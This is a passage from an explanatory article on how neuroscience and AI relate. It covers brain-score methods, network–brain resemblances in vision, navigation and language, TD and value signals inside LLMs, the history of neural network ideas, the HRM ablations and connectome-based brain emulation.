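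Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the whole theory of fast and slow systems. It treats a model as a set of nested learning problems, each updated at its own rate. An ordinary transformer has in effect only two rates, because its context changes with every token and its weights never change after training. The team's experimental model, Hope, adds rates in between. Some parts change every few tokens and others after much longer stretches of text, so the fast parts can take in recent material while the slow parts keep longer-lasting information. Hope predicted text slightly better than transformers of similar size, and found details in long documents better than other models that compress what they read. However, the largest version in those comparisons had only 1.3 billion weights, and doing well on a long document is much easier than remembering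 what a user taught it months before.

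## Do trained networks come to resemble brains anyway?

A network can learn differently from a brain and still end up with similar internal activity, because both may find the same solution to the same problem. Researchers have reported such resemblances in vision, navigation and language, and more recently have found something like dopamine's error signal inside LLMs. Some of these resemblances are real, but several of the best-known results depend heavily on how the researchers made the comparison. Even a real resemblance is weak evidence that the two learn in the same way.

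### How researchers score a resemblance

To compare a network with a brain, researchers present the same pictures or sentences to the network and to a person or animal, then look for a formula that predicts the brain's response from the network's activity. They need a formula because no unit in an artificial network corresponds to a particular neuron. The formula is usually a linear map, which multiplies each unit's activity by a fixed number and adds up the products. Researchers choose those numbers using some of the stimuli and test the map on the rest. They often call the test result a brain score.

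Suppose three pictures produce activity of 0, 1 and 2 in a network unit, and a neuron responds to them with 2, 4 and 6 spikes. The map that fits is 2 + 2 × activity. Four new pictures then test it:

| New picture | Unit's activity | Predicted spikes | Measured spikes | Squared error of the map | Squared error of always guessing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
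| C | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 12 | 20 |

The last column is the baseline, a guess that ignores the pictures and always gives the average from the first three. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, define the score as 1 minus the ratio of the map's error to the baseline's. Here it is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4, so the map explains 40% of the variance.

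Even a perfect model would score less than 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it meets the same picture. Suppose this noise, measured by showing each picture repeatedly, has a variance of 1. Always guessing 4 gives an average squared error of 20/4 = 5, and a perfect model would still have an error of about 1, so the highest possible score, called the noise ceiling, is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The map's score of 0.4 is half of this, so it captures 50% of the "explainable" variance.

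Real maps combine hundreds or thousands of units, and researchers fit a separate map for every neuron or recording site. A high score therefore means that the network's activity contains the information needed to predict the brain's response, in a form that is easy to extract. It doesn't show that any unit behaves like a neuron, or that the network reached its answer by the same steps as the brain.

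### Vision

The most influential early result came soon after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the modern boom in deep learning. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise objects could account for nearly half of the explainable variance in neural responses in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. Nobody had trained the network to imitate neurons, and a network trained directly to predict their responses did worse. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain.

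The order of processing also seemed to match. *STSBench*, a paper about recordings from monkey visual cortex, reports that later studies found a network's early layers best predict activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, while its later layers best predict activity in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that better image classifiers are no longer better models of the brain. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for comparing models with brains, the fit to inferior temporal cortex improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, when they explained roughly half of the variance. Among more accurate networks, the fit has declined. The team found the same reversal in a second set of recordings, using hundreds of networks from a standard library.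 Of these, 111 recognised objects as well as people do. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, fitted the neurons no better than a 2019 network designed for mobile phones.

The likely reason is that the newer networks have learned other ways to recognise things. Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts of each picture that mattered for recognising the object, then calculated which parts each network relied on. The most accurate networks relied more on features that people ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When the team trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, the networks fit the monkeys' neurons better.

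In that last experiment, the learning rule alone did not determine how closely a network resembled a monkey's visual cortex. Both kinds of network learned by gradient descent and differed only in their training signal, but one kind ended up more like the cortex than the other.

The match between layers and visual areas is also less informative than it looked. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans of people looking at pictures. A network with a separate branch for each visual area predicted activity in those areas accurately without building one area's representation on another's. The brain may well process images in stages, but a model doesn't need those stages to predict brain activity.

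### Grid cells in networks that navigate

A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many places that together form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and probably help the animal work out where it is from its own movements.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to track its position in a simulated enclosure, given only its speed and turning. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns of activity. The DeepMind team then built the network into an agent, which learned to find goals and take shortcuts. Since nobody had programmed the grids, the result suggested that they might be a natural solution for anything that has to navigate.

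Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested that idea in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training thousands of networks with different settings. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grids. The result depended heavily on the output the modeller chose. Networks trained to report their coordinates did not form grids. Grids appeared when the targets were simulated place cells with a particular activity profile, and the width the modeller chose for those cells determined the grid's spacing.

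Learning to navigate is therefore not enough to produce grid cells. The original result still shows that ordinary training can produce them under some conditions, which may be a clue about what the entorhinal cortex does. But a modeller who did not know about grid cells would have had little reason to choose those conditions, so the networks did not really predict them.

### Language

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with three sets of brain data: scans of people reading short passages, recordings from electrodes on the brains of five people reading single sentences, and scans of five people listening to stories. The best model, GPT2-XL (a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights), accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.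 The team took this as evidence that the brain's language system is built around prediction.

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles has reanalysed the same data twice, first in the paper by Feghhi and colleagues and then in a larger one. Its more damaging criticism is that Schrimpf's team, in the 2021 study, assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*).

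This matters because brain activity drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to the words. Suppose a reader is unusually alert during one passage, and the response to each of its four sentences is 6 instead of the usual 4. If three of those sentences are in the training set, a model can predict 6 for the fourth simply because it comes from the same passage. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that represents only which moments were close together and contains no information about language. With random splits, it did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets.

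When the team kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the training set, this baseline dropped to zero, as it should. GPT2-XL still had some predictive power, but it explained only about 3% of the variance on the passages, before any correction for noise. Much simpler features did about as well. In one of the two passage experiments, Feghhi and colleagues scored GPT2-XL at 0.032 and a combination of sentence length, position in the passage and fixed word vectors (lists of numbers that represent a word the same way in every context) at 0.025. In the other experiment, the simple features scored 0.040 and GPT2-XL scored 0.037.

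Across the three datasets, Hadidi and colleagues found that simple features of this kind account for more than 80% of the variance in brain activity that GPT2-XL explains. The same features account for over 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explains, which removes the main reason for thinking that the transformer's design is inherently brain-like. Among models that take context into account, the link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity also disappeared.

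These criticisms apply to three datasets, as the team acknowledges. Studies with more data and longer stories often do find that models that predict words better also fit brain activity better. Position in a sentence may also stand in for a real mental process, because activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning.

Later work supports a weaker version of the original claim. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the best-fitting layers were not the ones expected from theories based on prediction or information compression. The paper suggests that the fit may come mainly from word meanings, which a model and a listener could represent similarly even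 if they process sentences differently. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, GPT2-XL's predictions of brain activity were worst where social and emotional understanding or physical common sense was involved, and further training on those subjects improved them.

### Error signals inside language models

All of these scores are correlations. In a network, unlike in most brains, researchers can also switch off any part and see what changes. Two teams have used this method to look for reward signals inside LLMs.

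*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B on a simple game described in text. The model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to earn a reward. The first choice never earned a reward itself, so a player had to learn its value from what came later, the problem that temporal-difference (TD) learning solves. Over 30 rounds, the model often found the best strategy. Its choices matched those of a TD learner better than those of a learner that considered only immediate rewards. A smaller version of Llama did no better than chance.

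At each layer, Llama represents a token as 8,192 numbers, and one number can be involved in many concepts. The team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a small number of more specific features. The team then looked for features that rose and fell with the TD error. The best match, in the 34th of 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58. A search through many features will always turn up some that correlate by chance, so this is weaker evidence than it would be for a feature chosen in advance.

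The interventions are better evidence. When Demircan and colleagues set this single TD feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and behaved less like a TD learner. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same layer did not have that effect on its behaviour, but this was a lenient control, because a feature unrelated to the task may hardly have been active. Forcing the TD feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the traces of value and error in later layers.

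The team found similar signals in a task without rewards, where Llama predicted the next item in a random walk around a set of linked items. Its accuracy was 24.3%, close to the best possible for random steps, and fell to 18.9% when the team switched off the feature that best matched the error. This signal is more like the sensory errors Costa recorded in rats than an error about reward.

Mathematical results suggest that a transformer could calculate such errors. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes weights that make each layer carry out one round of TD learning on the examples in the context. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) proves that two layers are enough for a version of the method that also learns which actions to choose. Training may not find such weights, however. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a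 transformer on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments and found that it stored partial calculations as it went and looked them up when it had to decide, rather than using TD learning or standard planning with a world model.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for reward signals in models solving mathematics problems. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe worked almost as well with less than 1% of its inputs, which the team named "value neurons". The term "neuron" is loose here, because each one is a single number in the model's internal representation.

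The team then set the top 1% of these numbers to zero, one layer at a time, in a model with 7 billion weights. The model normally solved 75.2% of problems on a standard mathematics test.

| Layer | Accuracy without the value neurons | Accuracy without as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The same treatment in layer 2 hardly affected the model's ability to recall facts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons are specific to reward. A more ordinary explanation is that the treatment damages something that long answers depend on, since solving a mathematics problem takes a long chain of steps and recalling a fact does not. The team calls its causal evidence preliminary. Before the model starts writing, the value signal also predicts success only slightly better than the length of the question does. Given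 one question that a model will get right and one that it will get wrong, the probe picks the one it will get right 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for question length.

For the "dopamine neurons", the team had the model finish the solution several times from the end of each paragraph to estimate its chance of success at that point. If 3 out of 10 attempts succeed from one point and 8 out of 10 succeed a paragraph later, the error is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The activity of a small set of neurons followed these errors, and one neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Disabling value neurons in earlier layers disrupted that neuron's pattern. But the evidence that dopamine neurons signal errors is a modest correlation, averaging 0.28 across the layers of the smaller model. Still, when the team used the signal to choose among four candidate paragraphs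 at each step, three models solved an average of 72.3% of the problems, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

Neither study shows that LLMs learn from dopamine-like signals as animals learn from dopamine. Llama's weights did not change during the game, so the TD-like signal was part of how an already trained network produced its answers, and that method came from gradient descent on text. Value neurons occupied many of the same positions in a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they probably do not come from training on reward. Dopamine helps change an animal's synapses, but nobody has shown that an LLM's "dopamine neurons" have a comparable effect on its weights.

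### The dispute over foundation models of the brain

Some neuroscientists now train networks on brain data rather than wait for AI systems to become brain-like by accident. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building foundation models of human or mouse brains in 2026, and that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach.

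Meta's TRIBE v2 model predicts brain scans from video, sound and language. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that it was trained on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people and was several times as accurate as the usual linear methods. It can also make predictions for people whose scans were not in its training data. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* describes simulated experiments in which the model identified known brain regions, such as the one that responds to faces. On the cleanest data, its predictions for a group correlated with the real responses at about 0.4, which means they accounted for about 16% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise.

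On November 11, 2026, The Journal of Neuroscience published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. They planned to continue the debate in person four days later at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting.

The optimistic case rests partly on similarities between brains. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that populations of neurons produce similar collective patterns in different individuals, so a model can learn them by pooling data from many brains. Another essay, *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity*, argues that neuroscience should scale up its models, computing power and data as AI did. Sceptics reply that models can make predictions using shortcuts. *Linguistics and human brain*,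 a 2026 review, warns that a model may predict the brain's response to grammar from superficial facts about the words. Supporters of embodiment add that a brain's activity constantly shapes and responds to what the body does.

Sceptics can point to the language studies, where a model with no information about words matched GPT2-XL on a badly designed test. But a predictive model can help to explain the brain if researchers experiment on it. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes treating AI models the way biologists treat fruit flies, as systems to disturb and modify. A lesion that takes years to study in animals might take minutes to study in a model. Neuroscientists don't understand the models either, so to explain the brain they would still need to test the most surprising results in the laboratory.

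These models can't settle whether ordinary AI training leads to brain-like activity, because their developers trained them to match it.

### From similar activity to similar learning

In the spike-counting example, a standard formula finds the line 2 + 2 × activity in one step, while gradient descent reaches the same line through many small corrections. The finished line doesn't show which method produced it, and brain scores also compare finished systems. A good score is evidence that a network and a brain represent some of the same information, perhaps because they face the same problem. In Marr's terms, the score is evidence about the problem and the representation, which is part of the algorithm, but not about the procedure that built the representation.

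A poor score is equally hard to interpret. Schaeffer's team trained networks with much the same learning procedure, but only a minority of them formed grids. If a network fails to resemble the brain, the cause could be its data, training signal or architecture rather than its learning rule.

Comparing how two systems change as they learn comes closer to giving evidence about learning than any brain score does. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) found that optimising a layered model predicted changes in the visual cortex of monkeys trained on objects. This result doesn't single out backpropagation, because other learning rules that improve performance across several layers could predict similar changes. To tell them apart, researchers need experiments in which the rules make different predictions, as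 backpropagation and prospective configuration sometimes do.

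## How much of today's AI came from neuroscience?

AI systems resemble brains partly because their designers copied from brains. The idea of a network that stores what it has learned in adjustable connections came from neuroscience, and so did the layout of the first networks to recognise photographs well. Reinforcement learning came mainly from the psychology of animal learning. The transformer and the practice of training ever larger models to predict text, which together made LLMs possible, drew very little on neuroscience. People often overstate neuroscience's influence because they later notice that a method engineers invented for other reasons resembles the brain.

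### The perceptron and backpropagation

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logical switches. Their paper was the only one John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for a digital computer, according to *NeuroAI*, an essay in The Transmitter on the history of neuroscience and AI. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in 1958 with the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, which he presented in a psychology journal as a model of how the brain stores information. The essay also credits Donald Hebb, who had argued that learning happens at synapses, the connections between neurons. The perceptron fell out of use, but modern networks still learn by adjusting the strength of their connections.

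Rosenblatt did not copy Hebb's rule, though. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the weights only after a wrong answer, whereas Hebb's rule does not depend on error.

A single layer of these units cannot learn some simple tasks. Suppose a unit with two inputs should output 1 only when exactly one of them is on. It must output 0 when both are off, so the threshold can't be negative. Each weight alone must exceed the threshold, but then their sum does too, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and interest in neural networks fell sharply.

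Hidden layers remove the limit, but they have to be trained, and the method for training them, backpropagation, did not come from biology. Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to general methods for calculating derivatives and calls it "silly" to claim a biological origin. The psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, made the procedure famous in a 1986 paper. They conceded in the paper that, as it stood, the procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

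Yet Rumelhart and Hinton wanted to explain the mind. Both belonged to connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that explains thought through networks of simple units. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) argue that much of the success of today's AI models comes from connectionism. Many of the ideas behind today's AI therefore came from people who studied thought and behaviour, rather than from discoveries about neurons.

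### Convolution and dropout

The clearest case of copying from the brain is the convolutional network, the design behind AlexNet and many later image classifiers. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge at that angle anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that complex cells combine the outputs of simple cells. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modelled on the two types. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun's group trained a related design with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

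Engineers added weight sharing, in which a convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture, so it detects the same edge wherever it appears. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, while connecting every pixel of a 32-by-32 picture to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. The brain has no known way to share weights exactly, because two synapses in different parts of the visual cortex would have to keep exactly the same strength.

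Because the designers of convolutional networks copied the visual cortex, later findings that these networks resemble it are less surprising. Čevora points out that neuroscientists already thought of vision as pattern recognition in stages, and a convolutional network is a mathematical version of that idea. Some of the match between the network's layers and the stages of the visual system therefore comes from the design.

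Dropout resembles the failure of synapses in the brain, but that likeness may have had little to do with its invention. The technique switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. Synapses often fail to transmit a signal, and The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* links dropout to those failures. The Transmitter's history presents it as inspired by the occasional misfiring of neurons. But when Hinton's group described dropout at length in 2014, it gave sexual reproduction as a motivation, because a gene has to work well alongside a random selection of other genes.

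### Reinforcement learning and the Atari agent

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. The cats escaped faster with practice, and he concluded that animals repeat actions that bring satisfaction. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a related formula, in which an animal learns in proportion to the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it predicted. Sutton and Barto built on this work and also drew on control theory, a branch of engineering. Their temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), adds a prediction of what comes next, γV(s′), to the Rescorla-Wagner error, r − V(s).

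Sutton published the general method of temporal-difference learning in 1988, and by 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM had used it to train a strong backgammon program. Neuroscientists began to interpret Schultz's dopamine recordings as temporal-difference errors only in the following years, so the algorithm cannot have come from the dopamine system.

DeepMind's Atari agent, which the company described in full in 2015, combined several of these ideas. A convolutional network received the last four frames of a video game and estimated the future score from each joystick action. The agent usually chose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acted at random. Suppose it estimated 5 for an action, earned 1 point, and then estimated 5 for the best action available next. With γ = 0.99, the improved estimate for the first action is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so training would raise the original estimate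 toward 5.95. The same design learned 49 games, one at a time, and on 29 of them it achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score.

The DeepMind team called the agent's replay buffer biologically inspired, and the company's co-founder Demis Hassabis had studied the hippocampus as a neuroscientist. Neuroscience probably influenced DeepMind's decision to use the method, known as experience replay. But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had introduced it by 1992 as a way to learn more from each experience, two years before Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings of replay in sleeping rats.

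Replay made a large difference, whatever its origin. When the team removed only replay, the agent's average score in the game Breakout fell from about 317 to 10.

### The transformer and text prediction

In the mid-2010s, the leading networks for language were recurrent, meaning they fed their own activity back into themselves at every step. Circuits in the cortex also have many such loops. The Google team that designed the transformer in 2017 left the loops out so that training could make better use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. A recurrent network has to process words one after another, whereas a transformer can process every word of a training passage at the same time.

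It does this with a calculation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To calculate how much one token takes from another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and two tokens have the keys (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their scores are 2 and 0. Without its scaling step, the standard formula turns these scores into shares of 88% and 12%, and the first token receives the two tokens' values mixed in those proportions.

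The Transmitter's essay on intelligence argues that the attention mechanism in transformers has little to do with what neuroscientists call attention, and that neurons could hardly carry out the operation. Most network operations multiply activity by stored weights, as a synapse might, while transformer attention multiplies one set of activities by another. The essay adds that a transformer has no internal sense of time. It gets word order from a label attached to each position, and ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before answering a question unless it ran a separate program. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Zador, who is generally enthusiastic about learning from the brain, calls transformers "almost a counter-example" to the successes of that approach.

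The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) argues in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously* that transformers are the best available computational models of language and reasoning, and asks whether they might be unrecognized models of brain function. If they are, engineers independently arrived at a solution that had also evolved in brains. That would be an important fact about brains, but it would not make neuroscience a source of the design.

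Training on text prediction came from several fields and owes very little to neuroscience. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage. Engineers later used word predictions to improve speech recognition. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word because he wanted to know how much grammar it could learn, so connectionism also deserves some credit.

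Developers based the decision to scale up on measurements of the models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the loss fell smoothly as models grew, by about 5% each time the number of weights doubled, as long as data and computing power were not the limit. Developers could then estimate in advance, without a theory of the brain, how much a larger model would improve.

### Counting the influence

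Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, tried to measure the exchange between neuroscience and AI in a citation analysis published in October 2026. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he concludes that the connection is real and growing stronger, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. In his view, surprisingly little of the machinery behind recent AI achievements came from neuroscience. This fits the history of the main inventions, since the ones that most clearly drew on neuroscience date from the 1940s to the 1980s.

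Earlier work found that AI's influence on neuroscience also has limits. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, examined 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020 and found AI-related terms in the titles or abstracts of 26,374, about 3%. AI had become closely tied to research on neurodegenerative disease, but methods developed in one subfield of neuroscience rarely spread to others.

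The Transmitter published two replies to Duarte. One of them, *Citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI*, proposes following the people who carried ideas between the fields. The criticism is fair, because Hassabis's training probably affected what DeepMind tried in ways that wouldn't appear in any list of references, and researchers seldom cite the origin of an idea that everyone in their field already knows. But influence through people is much harder to measure, and it is easy to credit someone's education for an idea that came from somewhere else.

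The other reply, *The rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers represents a substantial footprint*, objects to judging neuroscience's influence by its share of a fast-growing field. If neuroscience inspired 100 of 1,000 AI papers in one year and 1,000 of 50,000 in a later year, its share would fall from 10% to 2% while the number of papers it inspired grew tenfold. The share is still the better guide to where the field's main ideas come from. The reply also argues that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. Those parallels can't settle a dispute about influence unless someone shows that the designers had the brain in mind.

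David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, saw the two fields separate while he worked in industry. In The Transmitter's *David Sussillo on persistence luck and the bonds between life and work*, he compares a network without loops to an assembly line and a recurrent network to a bustling conversation. He considers the recurrent network closer to the brain's architecture. Much of his research was on training recurrent networks, which transformers displaced in language tasks. A podcast interview with him, *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, covers a version of Sutton's "bitter lesson", that large amounts of data beat clever algorithms.

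Emily Singer's interview with Sussillo in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), also covers whether AI is now locked into transformers and the chips that run them. A brain-like design that runs poorly on those chips would look worse than it is and would attract less of the money needed to improve it. Sussillo thinks studying the brain may be the only way past AI's present limits. The interview's caption makes a more cautious claim, that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and may still benefit from it in the long term.

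### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A brain-inspired system may perform well for reasons other than its inspiration. A recent example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singaporean company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025. Its designers drew on the idea that different parts of the brain work at different speeds. A fast module works on details and updates several times for each update of a slow module, which is meant to hold a more abstract plan. The model had only 27 million weights, and its designers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in that test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, a newsletter review, notes that HRM beat far larger language models of the time.

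ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 32% on puzzles its designers had not seen, which was still impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to find out how much it contributes.

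| Change to HRM | Effect on its ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | A loss of at most about 5 percentage points |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of not at all | A gain of 13 points |
| Run the whole model eight times on its own answer instead of once | The score roughly doubles |
| Train only on the puzzles used for the evaluation, without the other training puzzles | A fall from 41% to 31% |

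Most of the performance therefore came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for another attempt, a feature that had received little attention. The fast and slow modules contributed little. They may have contributed less than 5 points, because HRM used more computation than the transformer that replaced it.

The last row of the table shows how much the model depended on the test puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the model has to train on the example grids of the puzzles it will face, as *How to Train Your HRM* explains. It does not see the answers to the test grids, but this is still quite different from a person solving a new puzzle by thinking.

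Simpler models soon did better. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model kept the repeated revision but replaced the two modules with one network of about 7 million weights. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper describing it won first place in the ARC Prize paper awards. It solved about 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles with one network and 82% with separate fast and slow networks.

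She also removed a shortcut in training. HRM's designers had sent errors back through only the last step of each cycle, which saved memory and, they argued, was more like learning in the cortex. With that shortcut, Jolicoeur-Martineau's own model solved only about 56% of the Sudoku puzzles. Ordinary backpropagation through the whole cycle raised that by about 30 points. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) leaves the two modules out of its description of HRM because ablations had shown that they were not the main reason for HRM's performance.

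The smaller model's score also came partly from less obvious sources. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that 10.75 percentage points came from running the model on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote among the answers. The model also receives a label that identifies the puzzle, and it solved no puzzles when the label was blank or random. It had evidently linked each puzzle's rule to its label during training and could not infer the rule from the grids alone.

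### What a fair comparison requires

ARC Prize's test suggests a procedure for anyone who credits a brain-inspired feature with a good result:

1. Build a plain system with the same number of weights. Train it on the same data with the same total computation, and spend as much effort on tuning it.
2. Remove or replace one feature at a time, and leave everything else alone.
3. Test both systems on problems that their designers have not seen.

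HRM's two modules had passed none of these tests when the model became famous. Replay in the Atari agent passed the second convincingly, but that doesn't show that imitating the hippocampus more closely would help. Čevora judged in 2019 that more detailed imitations of neurons, including networks that communicate in spikes, had given AI no advantage.

The comparison should also be made with different amounts of data, because a feature that helps with one amount can hurt with another. In 2020 Google researchers trained transformers to recognise pictures without the small sliding filters used in convolutional networks, a design copied from the visual cortex. The transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. The structure copied from the brain helped when pictures were scarce, but a network with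 enough of them could learn to do without it.

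## What designs are builders copying now?

AI builders today copy the structure of several existing systems and theories. Whole-brain emulation, the closest to biology, aims to reproduce a brain neuron by neuron. Other builders copy only the way neurons signal, the layout of the cortex, or the way animals learn from experience. Developers of LLMs depart furthest from biology. They copy what people have written and ignore how brains produced it. The most capable general-purpose systems of late 2026 are built this way. Designs closer to biology have worked only on narrower problems, and several are still mainly plans.

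### Whole-brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that produces the same behaviour as the original brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report contrasts this with an LLM trained on someone's diary. If a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the LLM would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

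The full procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal.
2. They preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.
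4. Programmers build a simulation with that wiring and use the recordings to set whatever the map leaves out.
5. They connect the simulation to a real or simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent maps of young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Even at the lower price, mapping a human brain with 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion.

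The fruit fly is the most complex animal with a complete map of its central nervous system. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents the first such map of a male. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. Although AI did much of the tracing, the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar map of a female, called BANC. Both maps include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a simulation can follow signals from the senses to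 the neurons that move the muscles.

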